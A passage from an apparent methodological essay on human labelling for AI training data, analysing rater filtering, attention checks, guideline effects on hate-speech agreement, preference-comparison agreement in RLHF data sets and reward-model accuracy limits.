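Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing randomly. Fleisig and colleagues concluded that filters based on labelling behaviour work best when they remove less than 5% of raters. The evidence is narrow, because only two of the 22 data sets they considered were usable. The others were often unusable because nobody had kept the spammers' answers. The earlier checks may also have misidentified some people.

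Filtering seems to be more common for subjective and social topics, such as hate speech, where it is riskier because people are especially likely to disagree sincerely. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Among papers that used crowdsourced labels, 72% of those on subjective and social topics reported filtering or validating the labels afterwards, compared with 62.5% of the rest.

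There is also evidence that many disputed labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to check preference labels, keeping those that two models supported and reversing those they contradicted. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals.

### Testing attention without testing opinion

A good attention check has an answer that every careful person would give, whatever they think about harm. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) describes three complementary checks. Workers had to select a specified option and get at least seven of eight practice comparisons right. Each practice comparison had an objectively correct answer; for example, one might pair a clearly short task with a clearly long one. Workers also saw five comparisons twice, with the options swapped the second time, and could contradict themselves on no more than two.

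A rater who always clicks the left-hand option contradicts themselves on all five swapped pairs. A rater who clicks at random has a 3.5% chance of passing the practice test and a 50% chance of passing the swap test, so fewer than 2% of such raters pass both. The swapped pairs should not be close calls, because even a careful rater who has to choose between two responses they see as equally good may choose differently the second time.

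Researchers can check whether raters of model outputs are paying attention by including responses they have deliberately spoiled. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) altered responses so that they deserved a low score on a particular quality. They removed raters who repeatedly missed the flaws and had others redo those raters' work. Average alpha was still only 0.28, although all three raters matched 81% of the time. The researchers attribute this gap to very uneven scores. There is no reason to expect a high alpha just because inattentive raters have been removed.

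*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) chose its test questions from items with very high agreement in an earlier round. This is sensible if the earlier raters were varied. But if they came from the screened team in which 82% hold view A, five of them would all call a disputed story safe about 37% of the time. The story could then become a test question that people with view B fail.

Evidence other than the labels can also help identify unreliable raters. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark that uses comparisons of long videos, flagged workers who had very short completion times and persistent errors on easy cases, then excluded 227 of them after manual review. Speed alone would be a poor test because some people read quickly, and so would a single attention check, because genuine raters sometimes fail one for innocent reasons.

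If a check passes 95% of careful applicants from each camp, 60% of the careful people hired still hold view A, and they agree on the dividing items 52% of the time, as before. To look for signs that a check removes dissent as well as carelessness, a developer can ask some of the people who failed it to explain their labels on disputed items. If many give coherent reasons, the check probably removed dissent.

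## Do detailed instructions reveal a shared construct or create one?

Even without dropping any raters or items, a developer can raise agreement by giving raters more precise instructions. In the earlier example about crime stories, adding one sentence about fiction to the instructions would have raised alpha from 0.69 to 1, whether that sentence called the stories safe or harmful.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own view, so the labels work like survey responses. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply a stated rule whatever their own view, so the labels consistently express one belief. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs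 prescriptive ones.

Under descriptive instructions, agreement measures at best how subjective the question is. Under prescriptive instructions, it is a useful, if noisy, measure of quality, because a disagreement means that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines left a gap. Two of the 11 abusive-language data sets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed fitted neither description, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. One of the two listed detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the rater to decide what is problematic.

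### The same 200 posts under three sets of instructions

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 online workers in the UK to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | What the raters read | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
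| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question about criteria, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The study needed a control group because the prescriptive and descriptive groups differed in more than one way. Prescriptive raters had detailed guidelines, but they also answered a question about criteria instead of personal feelings. Control raters answered that same question with only a short definition of hate speech, as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one. They agreed no more than the descriptive raters, who gave their personal opinions, so the change of question and a short definition can't explain the prescriptive group's 0.78. The detailed guidelines are the most likely explanation, but the prescriptive question also included a request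 to be objective and disregard personal feelings. The control question didn't, so that request may account for some of the difference. The control and descriptive groups also showed no systematic difference in which posts their raters disagreed on, which suggests that people with a one-line definition fall back on their own views.

Prevalence doesn't explain the result either. The agreement and kappa figures together imply that the more common label made up 80% to 83% of all labels in each group. At those rates, raters in the descriptive group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, so their 73.9% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20.

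The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. The researchers deliberately chose posts that had split three earlier raters two to one, and instructions can't raise agreement as much where people already agree. They also tested only one set of detailed guidelines, so we don't know whether a different set of similar length would also have produced 0.78, but with different posts marked hateful.

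### Clearing up confusion or choosing a policy

Perhaps the raters already shared an idea of hate speech and the guidelines only clarified the details, or perhaps they had different ideas and set them aside to apply the one in the guidelines. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes "noise", such as disagreement due to unclear guidelines, from "signal", which comes from raters' beliefs and which researchers should record.

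Confusion sometimes seems to be the main cause of disagreement. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), raters sorted the outputs of an older chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, in part by whether it had answered, partly answered or failed to answer. They disagreed on about 8% of labels for one version of the model before the team wrote guidelines, and on about 3% afterwards. Many disputes were about what counted as a partial answer, which has little to do with values. But the team didn't assign the guidelines at random, so the raters may also have improved with practice.

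The same guidelines for labeling harm can both reveal a shared construct and create one. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the causes of disagreement in DICES-350, the safety data set that 123 people labeled. For each rater, they trained a simple model to find which features of a conversation led that person to answer "unsafe", then compared it with a similar model of the experts' gold labels.

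Some raters answered "unsafe" whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely, apparently because they judged the whole conversation instead of the reply. A clearer instruction would fix this without overriding anyone's opinion about harm. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objection has merit and that the policy is ambiguous. A new sentence in the guidelines would end this disagreement too, but whoever wrote it would have to decide which side was right. Both edits would raise kappa, so the increase alone would not show whether an edit had clarified the task or decided what counts as safe.

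### How labels move with the wording

If detailed rules mostly uncovered a shared idea, it shouldn't matter much who wrote them. For hate speech, there is good reason to expect that it does. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five matters that a definition has to settle or deliberately leave open: which groups it covers, whether dominant groups count, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference is needed, and what effect the words might have. Belgian law, for example, protects people on the basis of language, while Dutch law does not. Two careful teams could easily settle these matters differently, especially if one worked for a platform that wants a pleasant atmosphere and the other for a prosecutor.

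In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had law students judge posts from existing data sets against definitions taken from Canadian law and platform policies. In a sample of 20 posts from a set on implicit hate speech, the original labels marked nine as hateful, and the students found no violations. In another sample of ten posts, the count fell from seven to zero. One post asked how anyone could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will", which the researchers class as discrimination but not as hate speech in the legal sense. In a third sample of 20 posts, the count rose from eight to ten, even though the new standard sounds stricter. The samples are tiny, and the raters changed along with the definition, so the results show that labels can change a lot but not how much of the change came from the wording.

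Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, better isolated the effect of the definition. They randomly gave 56 people one of two surveys about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis. One survey showed Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other gave no definition. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The short definition in the later experiment by Röttger and colleagues also failed to help.

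The two groups nevertheless ranked the tweets similarly. The share of people in one group who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. Ross and colleagues conclude that both groups were measuring the same construct. The correlation is some support for a shared idea of hate speech that individuals apply unevenly. But it would also be high if both groups reacted to the same slurs, and it doesn't show whether one group flags tweets more readily than the other.

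The layout of the screen can change labels even when the definition stays the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. The share of labels marking hate speech was lowest, at 26.8%, when raters saw hate speech and offensive language as options on one screen, and highest, at 33.5%, when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Alpha between the majority labels from different layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60. Part of this disagreement must be ordinary variation between raters, since each majority came from just three people, so the difference in shares is better evidence of a layout effect.

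Automated graders have the same weakness. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label those 3,000 tweets using the same definitions but 12 task designs, which differed in details such as whether the model saw tweets singly or in batches of six. The median kappa was 0.91 when a model repeated the same design, 0.76 when the design changed, and 0.54 when the model's labels were compared with the human majority's. A team that tested one design would see only the 0.91, which measures stability.

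### What would separate the two explanations

A direct test is to have a second team write detailed rules for the same concept and purpose without seeing the first team's rules. New raters would then apply each rulebook to the same disputed items. Suppose kappa is 0.78 among raters using the same rulebook. If kappa between raters using different rulebooks is also close to 0.78, the rulebooks probably describe something that both teams recognised beforehand. If it is 0.30, the agreement within each group reflects its rulebook rather than a shared concept. The teams should have varied backgrounds, because people with the same outlook might make the same choices. The hate speech studies above come close to this test, but none is a full version of it.

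Researchers can also ask raters whether they personally agree with the labels they gave. Raters should agree that a post is hateful if the guidelines cleared up their confusion, but those who set their own opinions aside may say that it breaks the rule and that they don't see the harm.

Reading a rule may change raters' personal views, so it matters when researchers ask for them. Ross and colleagues had participants say whether each tweet was hate speech and then whether Twitter should ban it. People without a definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. Among people who saw Twitter's rule, both figures were 32.6%, and the two answers differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the rule itself probably raised support for bans, and the matching answers may not show strong endorsement of the rule-based labels. Ross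 and colleagues think that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. Some may also have taken the second question to be about what Twitter's rule required. It would be safer to collect personal views before raters see any rules, or from a separate group.

Röttger and colleagues already have such a group. If their guidelines only cleared up confusion, the posts that prescriptive raters marked hateful should be those that drew the most "hateful" votes from descriptive raters. If the guidelines replaced people's views, prescriptive raters should have almost unanimously marked some posts hateful that few descriptive raters did. The published averages can't show which happened. Assuming "hateful" was the rarer answer, they are consistent with descriptive raters flagging about 60% of the posts that break the rules and 12% of the rest. They are equally consistent with descriptive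 raters' opinions following something that the rules ignore. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' labels post by post, but anyone can do so because the labels are public.

### When a policy label is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. If a label means only "this breaks policy X", raters don't have to share a view of harm, just as two football referees can agree on an offside call even if both dislike the offside rule. Agreement produced by the rules is what the developer wants. With independent raters and written guidelines, a kappa of 0.78 is good evidence that another team could apply policy X in much the same way. The developer can then enforce the policy consistently, or compare how often two models break it. Prescriptive guidelines also put the chosen belief in writing, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so outsiders can challenge it.

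When a table heading changes "breaks policy X" to "harmful", readers can wrongly conclude that people agree about which outputs are harmful. In the experiment with 60 raters, the prescriptive group reached a kappa of 0.78 for hate speech, but people from the same pool who gave their own views on the same posts reached only 0.20. A paper that described only the prescriptive group could truthfully report the 0.78, but that figure is no evidence of public agreement, because the instructions told raters to leave out their own opinions.

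Advice on building data sets can encourage developers to mistake agreement on a policy for agreement about harm. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, writes that strict guidelines "would enforce high inter-annotator agreement" on cases otherwise open to discussion, so developers need not hire people who share the targets' experiences. That is reasonable for enforcing a policy, but if guidelines can make almost any raters agree, their agreement is weak evidence of what they, or the people targeted, consider harmful. A developer who wants to claim both that raters apply the policy consistently and that people agree about what is harmful could name the policy in the label and publish a separate agreement figure from people who gave their own view of the same items.

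### Rules that are easy to apply

Agreement can rise while a rulebook fails to measure even what its own authors meant by harm. The easiest rules to apply consistently refer to something visible, such as a slur or a quantity, which may be only loosely connected to the harm.

One way to avoid vague judgments is to ask raters narrower questions and derive the label from their answers. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, tried this with 15 newspaper comments and two groups of 12 people. Raters who decided directly whether a comment met the definition in Maltese criminal law had a kappa of 0.54. The other group answered questions about the comment's attitude, its target and how it expressed that attitude. The researchers counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority, and contained a suggestion or a threat. Kappa for these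 derived labels was 0.69. With only 15 comments, the difference is only suggestive. It is also partly due to the formula, because no one in the second group had to decide whether a comment was hate speech.

A formula that turns an item's features into a verdict may find a violation where people who judge the item against the rule would not. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested simple rules, including a dress code and a comment policy. Some participants said only whether listed features were present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The feature answers produced more violations than the direct judgments did, by 15 to 20 percentage points for school meals and pets and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments.

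Teams sometimes revise rules to reach an agreement threshold. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), raters judged whether a chatbot had changed its position on principle or had capitulated. Their agreement fell short of the preset threshold of 0.7. The researchers then required a verbatim quotation for every "principled" label, made "capitulation" the default for ambiguous cases, and added a category for borderline ones. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for another. The paper acknowledges that the new rubric is more conservative about applying the "principled" label. Raters could now agree that a chatbot had capitulated even if it had good reasons for changing its position but didn't express them in a quotable phrase.

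*Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), a paper on using language models to label texts, argues that valid labels must come from the process the construct specifies, not from "surface correlates". The same requirement applies to human raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses about chemicals would help someone hurt others. Raters who judge this for themselves each catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 45 harmless responses, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is about 0.56. The developer wants a higher kappa and tells them to flag any response that gives a quantity. Quantities appear in 80 of the harmful responses and in 50 harmless ones, such as instructions for diluting bleach.

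Everyone can spot a quantity, so kappa rises to 1. But the raters now miss 20 harmful responses instead of 10, and wrongly flag 50 harmless ones instead of 45. Giving new raters only the written guidelines would expose undocumented training, but not this problem, because the new raters would also look for quantities and make all the same mistakes.

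## What does an agreement rate of about 73% mean for preference comparisons?

A developer can tell raters to flag every response that gives a quantity, but it is much harder to write a rule for which of two decent answers is better. Raters who make preference comparisons therefore rely heavily on their own judgment, and their agreement is usually modest. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time. They might have been fairly careful and sometimes made mistakes, or they might have wanted different things. The rate is compatible with both explanations, but a model trained on the comparisons should treat mistakes differently from differences in preference.

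### Why comparisons differ from harm labels

A preference comparison may have no correct answer, whereas someone can check whether raters applied a harm policy correctly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is a mistake.

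Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation. They spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time, so a rate near 70% doesn't have to come from haste or ignorance. *MKA* (2026) used the same agreement measure for a different question, whether a piece of work met a specific requirement, and human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The researchers had kept mainly factual, quantitative and structural requirements, which leave little room for taste.

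Many comparison tasks also have no option for "equally good". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left it out so that raters would look harder for small differences. Raters may well have found some, since the combined preference still favoured one response 45.5% of the time when both had the same helpfulness score. But if three indifferent people each toss a coin between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", they are unanimous 25% of the time, and their answers look like a real preference. Indifferent raters may also fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer response, which would make them agree often even though none of them prefers either response.

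### Noise or division

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that each rater picks it with probability *q*, making mistakes independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.726

This gives a *q* of about 0.84, which means that each rater picks the worse answer about one time in six.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people consistently prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. The chance that two randomly chosen people agree follows the same formula, so it is again 72.6%.

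| | Shared standard, random mistakes | Fixed tastes, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Majority of three chooses | the better answer, 93% of the time | the larger group's favourite, 93% of the time |
| One rater repeats an earlier choice | 72.6% | 100% |

The 93% is *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), the chance that at least two of three raters choose the more popular answer. If raters disagree because they make mistakes, voting cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%. If they disagree because their tastes differ, voting corrects nothing and makes the minority's preference harder to see.

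Raters probably both slip and differ in taste. Asking the same people again, once they have forgotten their first answers, can estimate how much each contributes to disagreement. If raters repeated 85% of their choices, for example, the 72.6% agreement rate would imply that tastes split about 90–10 and that each rater slipped about 8% of the time.

These calculations assume that raters are equally careful and that all pairs are equally difficult. The second assumption is especially doubtful. Raters might all agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the other 55%, which also gives an agreement rate of about 73%. A majority vote would then be no better than a single rater, because raters have no shared preference on the pairs where they choose at random. The repeat test wouldn't reveal this, since raters would still match their own earlier choices about 73% of the time.

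Counting the votes on each pair can help identify why raters disagree, but only with more than three raters. Five raters would be unanimous on 41% of pairs if all pairs were equally difficult, and on 49% in the coin-toss example. With three raters and two options, a 72.6% agreement rate always means they were unanimous on 58.9% of pairs, whatever the cause of the disagreements.

*TripScore* (2025), which presents a way to score AI travel plans, illustrates how a check can miss this problem. It assumes that every judgment has a true answer among three options and that raters err at random, and uses this to convert 71.7% agreement between pairs of raters into a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. It then predicts a rate of agreement among all three raters that closely matches the observed 59.0%. This match does little to show that a true answer exists, because 71.7% agreement between pairs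 already forces unanimity to be at least 57.5%, and fixed tastes in the same proportions would give exactly the same prediction.

Even if raters share a standard, "better" in this calculation only means the answer they tend to choose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If most raters are fooled by such links, a majority vote will choose the wrong response more often than one rater would.

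### Agreement rates since 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported low agreement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF for language. They asked hired raters to choose the best of four texts. In one task, raters picked the most positive continuation of a story, and in another they picked the best summary of a Reddit post.

| Who chose the same text | Story continuations | Reddit summaries |
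|---|---|---|
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired raters, which appears to be a slip.

The researchers' 61% agreement with four options is about as good as InstructGPT's 72.6% with two. Bennett's S, which corrects for the number of options, is 0.48 for the first figure and 0.45 for the second.

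When comparing summaries, the hired raters agreed more with one another than with the researchers, although the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were quickly checking whether a summary copied sentences from the post, since copied sentences are usually accurate. One model trained on these choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time. A shared shortcut would raise agreement among the hired raters.

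Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found "poor average agreement (about 63%)" between researchers and crowdworkers. They had not selected workers for agreement, and had largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Their largest preference model (also called a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This could be because training averaged out individual mistakes, or because the researchers tended to share the workers' most common taste.

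Asking for one overall verdict can cause disagreement, because raters who agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer can still disagree about which quality matters more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Newer data sets often record how strongly raters prefer a response and report a weighted kappa. Two examples that researchers still used for training in 2026 are MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair and could call it a tie. NVIDIA later added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2.

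| Data set | Judgments included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | All, with preferences worked out from separate scores | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Closest three per pair, without widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | As above, without near-ties | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Closest three per pair, without widely split pairs | 0.890 |

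The first two figures are from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual judgments, including those on pairs that NVIDIA had dropped. Before filtering, kappa was between 0.27 and 0.49 in all three data sets for which it was reported. NVIDIA removed 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as near-ties, including cases where two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. The lower, unfiltered figures are the better guide to how often people prefer the same response.

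### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
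|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreements reflected individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes, with more than 75% influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. This is good evidence that people could reasonably disagree about many of the pairs. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and they agreed moderately with each other about them, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also did not ask the raters to judge the pairs again. A rater with no settled view about length might choose the long answer one day and the short one the next, and the researchers would still have listed length as the cause.

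The 39% for MultiPref doesn't establish that tastes differ either, since four raters who shared a standard and each chose the better answer 84% of the time would split on 51% of pairs. The comparison is only rough because MultiPref allowed ties and the researchers left out weak disagreements.

Other researchers treat much of the disagreement as error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the data set from Bai and colleagues, are noise. That seems high, because if 39% of crowdworkers' choices were wrong, even researchers who never made a mistake would have agreed with them only 61% of the time, slightly less than the 63% observed. The two figures come from different samples, so they don't strictly conflict, but they leave almost no room for researchers' mistakes or differences in taste.

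### What training does with disagreement

Most reward models give each response a score, *r*, and turn the difference between two scores into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of RLHF from a statistical perspective, points out that the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. If 84% of the labels on many similar pairs favour one kind of response, the best-fitting difference between the model's scores for the two kinds is about 1.6, whether the other 16% are mistakes or sincere choices. If the developer first takes a majority vote of three labels per pair, the split becomes 93–7 and the difference grows to about 2.6.

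If the 16% were slips, tuning the main model towards higher scores does what the developer wants, because it can learn to choose the better answer more consistently than the raters did. If the 16% were sincere choices, the same training favours a style that 16% of people like less. If the same people are in the minority each time, they will rarely get the answers they prefer.

The review describes a common extension that gives each rater a "rationality" parameter, so some raters choose more randomly than others. This extension still treats disagreement as noise, because a less rational rater is closer to tossing a coin but never reliably prefers the opposite response. Other versions let preferences depend on information about the rater, which can represent real differences in taste.

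Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority votes or every individual label, and tested them on 500 other pairs from each data set. The models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. Using the difference between the model's scores for the two responses to identify divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

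Keeping every label was therefore not enough. The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of likely scores for each response. The best of these ranked a pair that raters disagreed on as more contested than a pair they agreed on about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest improvement, but it came with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting which response raters preferred.

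### How accurate can a reward model be?

Developers often test a reward model by checking how well it predicts human choices on comparisons held back from training. Disagreement among raters limits the score. If every pair splits 84–16 and each test label comes from one person, a model that always picks the more popular answer matches the label 84% of the time, and no model can do better without information about the rater. With that information, a model could in principle reach 100% if the split reflects fixed tastes, but would stay at 84% if it reflects random mistakes.

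The highest expected accuracy is lower when pairs vary in difficulty. In the example where raters agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, it is about 73%. For any mixture of two-option pairs with average agreement of 72.6%, it lies between 72.6%, as in that example, and 83.6%, when all pairs are equally difficult.

If InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate applies to the pairs used to test its reward models, the models' 72.4% accuracy could be almost as high as rater disagreement allows, or about 11 points below that limit. To narrow that range, a developer needs the votes on individual pairs from more than three raters.

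The limit also depends on the test labels. If each label is a majority vote of three, the best possible score is 93% when every pair splits 84–16, but still about 73% in the coin-toss example. NVIDIA's best reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.1% on RewardBench. That is consistent with these limits because RewardBench uses pairs where one response is meant to be clearly better, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths problem.

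*TASTE* (2026), a data set in which five designers judged each pair of AI-generated designs, shows how easy it is to miscalculate an upper bound for a model. The paper gives 74.1% as a natural upper bound, intended to measure how often one rater matches the majority of the other four. But its formula is the share of all five votes that went to the winner, so it counts each rater's own vote as part of the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69% by this formula, although each would match the others only half the time.

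Even a correct figure for one rater would not be an upper bound for a model, because a model can learn to avoid individual raters' mistakes. If every pair had a better answer and raters chose it 84% of the time, a perfect model would match the majority of five on 97% of pairs. *TASTE* also calculates a second ceiling, which assumes a model can always predict four-to-one and unanimous votes but can only guess on three-to-two splits. *TASTE* says accuracy above 78% probably indicates leaked test data or a faulty answer key. Such a score is a reasonable cause to look for errors, but a good model could also exceed 78% if some three-to-two splits were predictable.

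*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) proposes dividing each item's raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one group's labels and testing the model on the other's. Otherwise, chance patterns in the same few votes would affect both the ceiling and the test. The paper treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked labels or mismatched procedures, rather than concluding that the model is superhuman.

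### Weighting raters or keeping several answers

Some researchers try to make better use of disagreement by estimating which raters to trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be a tie. Their method works as follows:

1. It estimates the true preference for each pair from the raters' votes.
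2. It estimates how often each rater matches those preferences, then uses the results to revise the preferences, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.
3. It drops pairs whose estimated true preference is a tie.
4. It gives the remaining pairs more influence on training when reliable raters agree.

The method raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores across two small models, two data sets and three training methods, though many of the gains were small. It also classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. If those pairs were close calls, dropping them kept training from treating arbitrary choices as preferences.

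The main objection is that a rater with an unusual but consistent taste will look unreliable. Suppose that 40% of pairs compare a long answer with a short one, and that most raters always prefer the long one. On the other 60%, everyone matches the estimated true preference 90% of the time. Ignoring ties, a rater who always prefers short answers matches it on 54% of all pairs, and a rater who always prefers long ones matches it on 94%. The rater who prefers short answers is just as consistent, but the method would give their votes less weight, even on pairs where length doesn't matter.

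Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the problem remains because the method still scores raters by how well they match that preference. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify individual raters, so the researchers used the position of each judgment in the data as a substitute. A single "rater" could therefore combine many people.

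The benchmark results don't resolve the objection either, because both benchmarks use a model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested the judging prompt from one of them, Arena-Hard, on MultiPref. With that prompt, the judge named a winner on 73.8% of pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. A higher score from such a judge doesn't show whether people with minority tastes got better answers.

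Another approach is to let several answers count as acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when the present country was formed. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, mostly on contested social topics. Three participants judged each response separately as acceptable or not, so they didn't have to choose a winner.

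On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only one winner discards valid answers, including those that reflect minority perspectives, and that forced choices can make people appear to agree. Their study had no forced-choice group, so it doesn't measure how large that effect is.

The 79% is also weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses. Participants gave written reasons, so they probably weren't answering at random. But the figure mainly shows that they often accepted more than one response, not that they agreed on which ones.

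A developer could ask both kinds of question, first whether each response is acceptable and then which is better. For the necklace question, 84% of raters might prefer the short answer while nearly everyone accepts both, so a model could reasonably give either. Another MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says physical discipline is never acceptable. If 84% of raters preferred the second response because they found the first unacceptable, the developer would have to decide whether the model should ever give the first.

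## What happens when the same items are labelled again?

An agreement figure is useful mainly for predicting how similar the labels would be if people labelled the items again. Researchers can test this prediction by having the items relabelled, either by new raters to check replicability or by the original ones to check stability. But relabelling costs money that could pay for labelling new items, and few researchers do it.

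### The same raters, weeks later

The earlier count of only 56 papers reporting a stability test, out of more than 80,000, comes from *Consistency is Key* (2023). Many of the 80,000 did not need one, but even the 56 papers' tests were often limited. Fifteen papers did not give enough information to work out the time between the two rounds of labelling. Most of the other 41 repeated items in the same session, when raters may remember their answers. Only one of the 56 was about abusive language.

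In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers fluent in English whether 96 texts were hateful, showing half in each language. In a second round two to eight weeks later, half of the texts reappeared in the other language. The results cover the 22 people who passed every attention check.

On average, these people repeated their earlier answer on 74.5% of the texts (kappa 0.49), while two different people agreed on 64.2% (Fleiss' kappa 0.28). Much of the apparent disagreement between people therefore came from individuals changing their own answers. If nobody had done so, raters would have agreed with each other about 79% of the time, under the simple model of slips and fixed tastes used earlier for preference comparisons.

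Raters were slightly more consistent when a text came back in the other language (76.9%) than in the same one (72.3%), though the researchers consider 96 texts too few to settle the matter. Consistency varied far more between individuals, from 20.0% to 91.6%. Labelling by coin toss would give about 50%, so the rater at 20% was not simply guessing. They may have flagged nearly everything in one round and only the obvious cases in the other. Without that rater, the average would be about 77%.

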